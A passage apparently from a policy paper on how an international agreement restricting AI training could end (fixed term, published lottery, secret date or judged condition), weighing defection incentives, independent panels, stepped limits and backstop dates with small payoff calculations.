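| **Temptation near the end** | High if renewal is unlikely | Constant, and low if the hazard is low | High for anyone who knows the date | Rises as the condition comes into view |
| **Planning** | Easiest, until renewal is in doubt | Known odds but no date | Rumours and guesses | Depends on the forecasts |
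| **What a legislature approves** | A number of years | Public odds | A date it cannot read | A test and a judge |
| **Main effect of withdrawal rights** | A member can leave early but has less need to | A known last day replaces the draw | A member that knows the date can leave first | A member can leave before an unwelcome finding |
| **Who gains influence** | Members that can block renewal | Nobody, if the draw is secure | The keeper and the best spies | The judge and those who appoint it |
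| **Risk of permanence** | Low if the agreement lapses by default | Low if the yearly odds stay high | Low if the date is near | High if the judge can keep refusing |

### What drafters can offer in reply

Publishing the odds addresses some of these objections. A legislature can insist on a higher or lower chance of ending, and an excluded country can check the draw as easily as a member can. Drafters can address the complaint that a lottery ignores safety by delaying the first draw until the joint body has passed its safety tests, as suggested earlier. This again requires a judge, but the judge's decision would start the lottery instead of ending the restraints.

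An independent panel is more acceptable if no single member can choose its experts. Excluded countries could nominate some of them, and the panel could publish its reasons. Both measures would make the panel's findings fairer, but they would also help members predict those findings, and therefore when the agreement will end, because more governments would have contacts on the panel and everyone could follow its reasoning.

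If the limit on training rises in steps, as Finke proposes, legislatures and outside countries can see the results of each step before accepting the next, and planners face several small changes instead of a large one. The effect on defection is less clear. With a 10% hazard and a prize of 17, restraint and cheating are each worth 20. If a step halves the benefits of restraint, the gain from a year's cheating, and the prize, then restraint and cheating are each worth 10, and the temptation to cheat is as strong as before. Steps reduce the temptation only if the prize shrinks faster than the benefits of restraint, which might happen if a secret training run could achieve little more than a legal one.

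A backstop date reassures legislatures and excluded countries that the monopoly cannot last forever. Its price is that members have a known last year again. Suppose that the one-in-five lottery has a backstop, that the prize is 5, and that each member expects the other to restrain itself until the agreement ends. Restraint is then worth more than cheating only while at least eight years remain:

| Backstop | Last year in which restraint is worthwhile | Chance that the agreement outlasts that year |
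|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | Year 3 | 51% |
| Year 20 | Year 13 | 5% |
| Year 30 | Year 23 | 0.6% |

A backstop would weaken the guard against late defection more if the parties used backward induction, but the experiments suggest that people rarely reason so far ahead, so a 20- or 30-year backstop weakens it fairly little. A ten-year backstop weakens it a lot even if nobody uses backward induction.

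Drafters could soften the backstop by having legislatures vote on renewal when it arrives. The drafters would still have to decide what happens if no vote takes place, as with the deadline in Forethought's draft.
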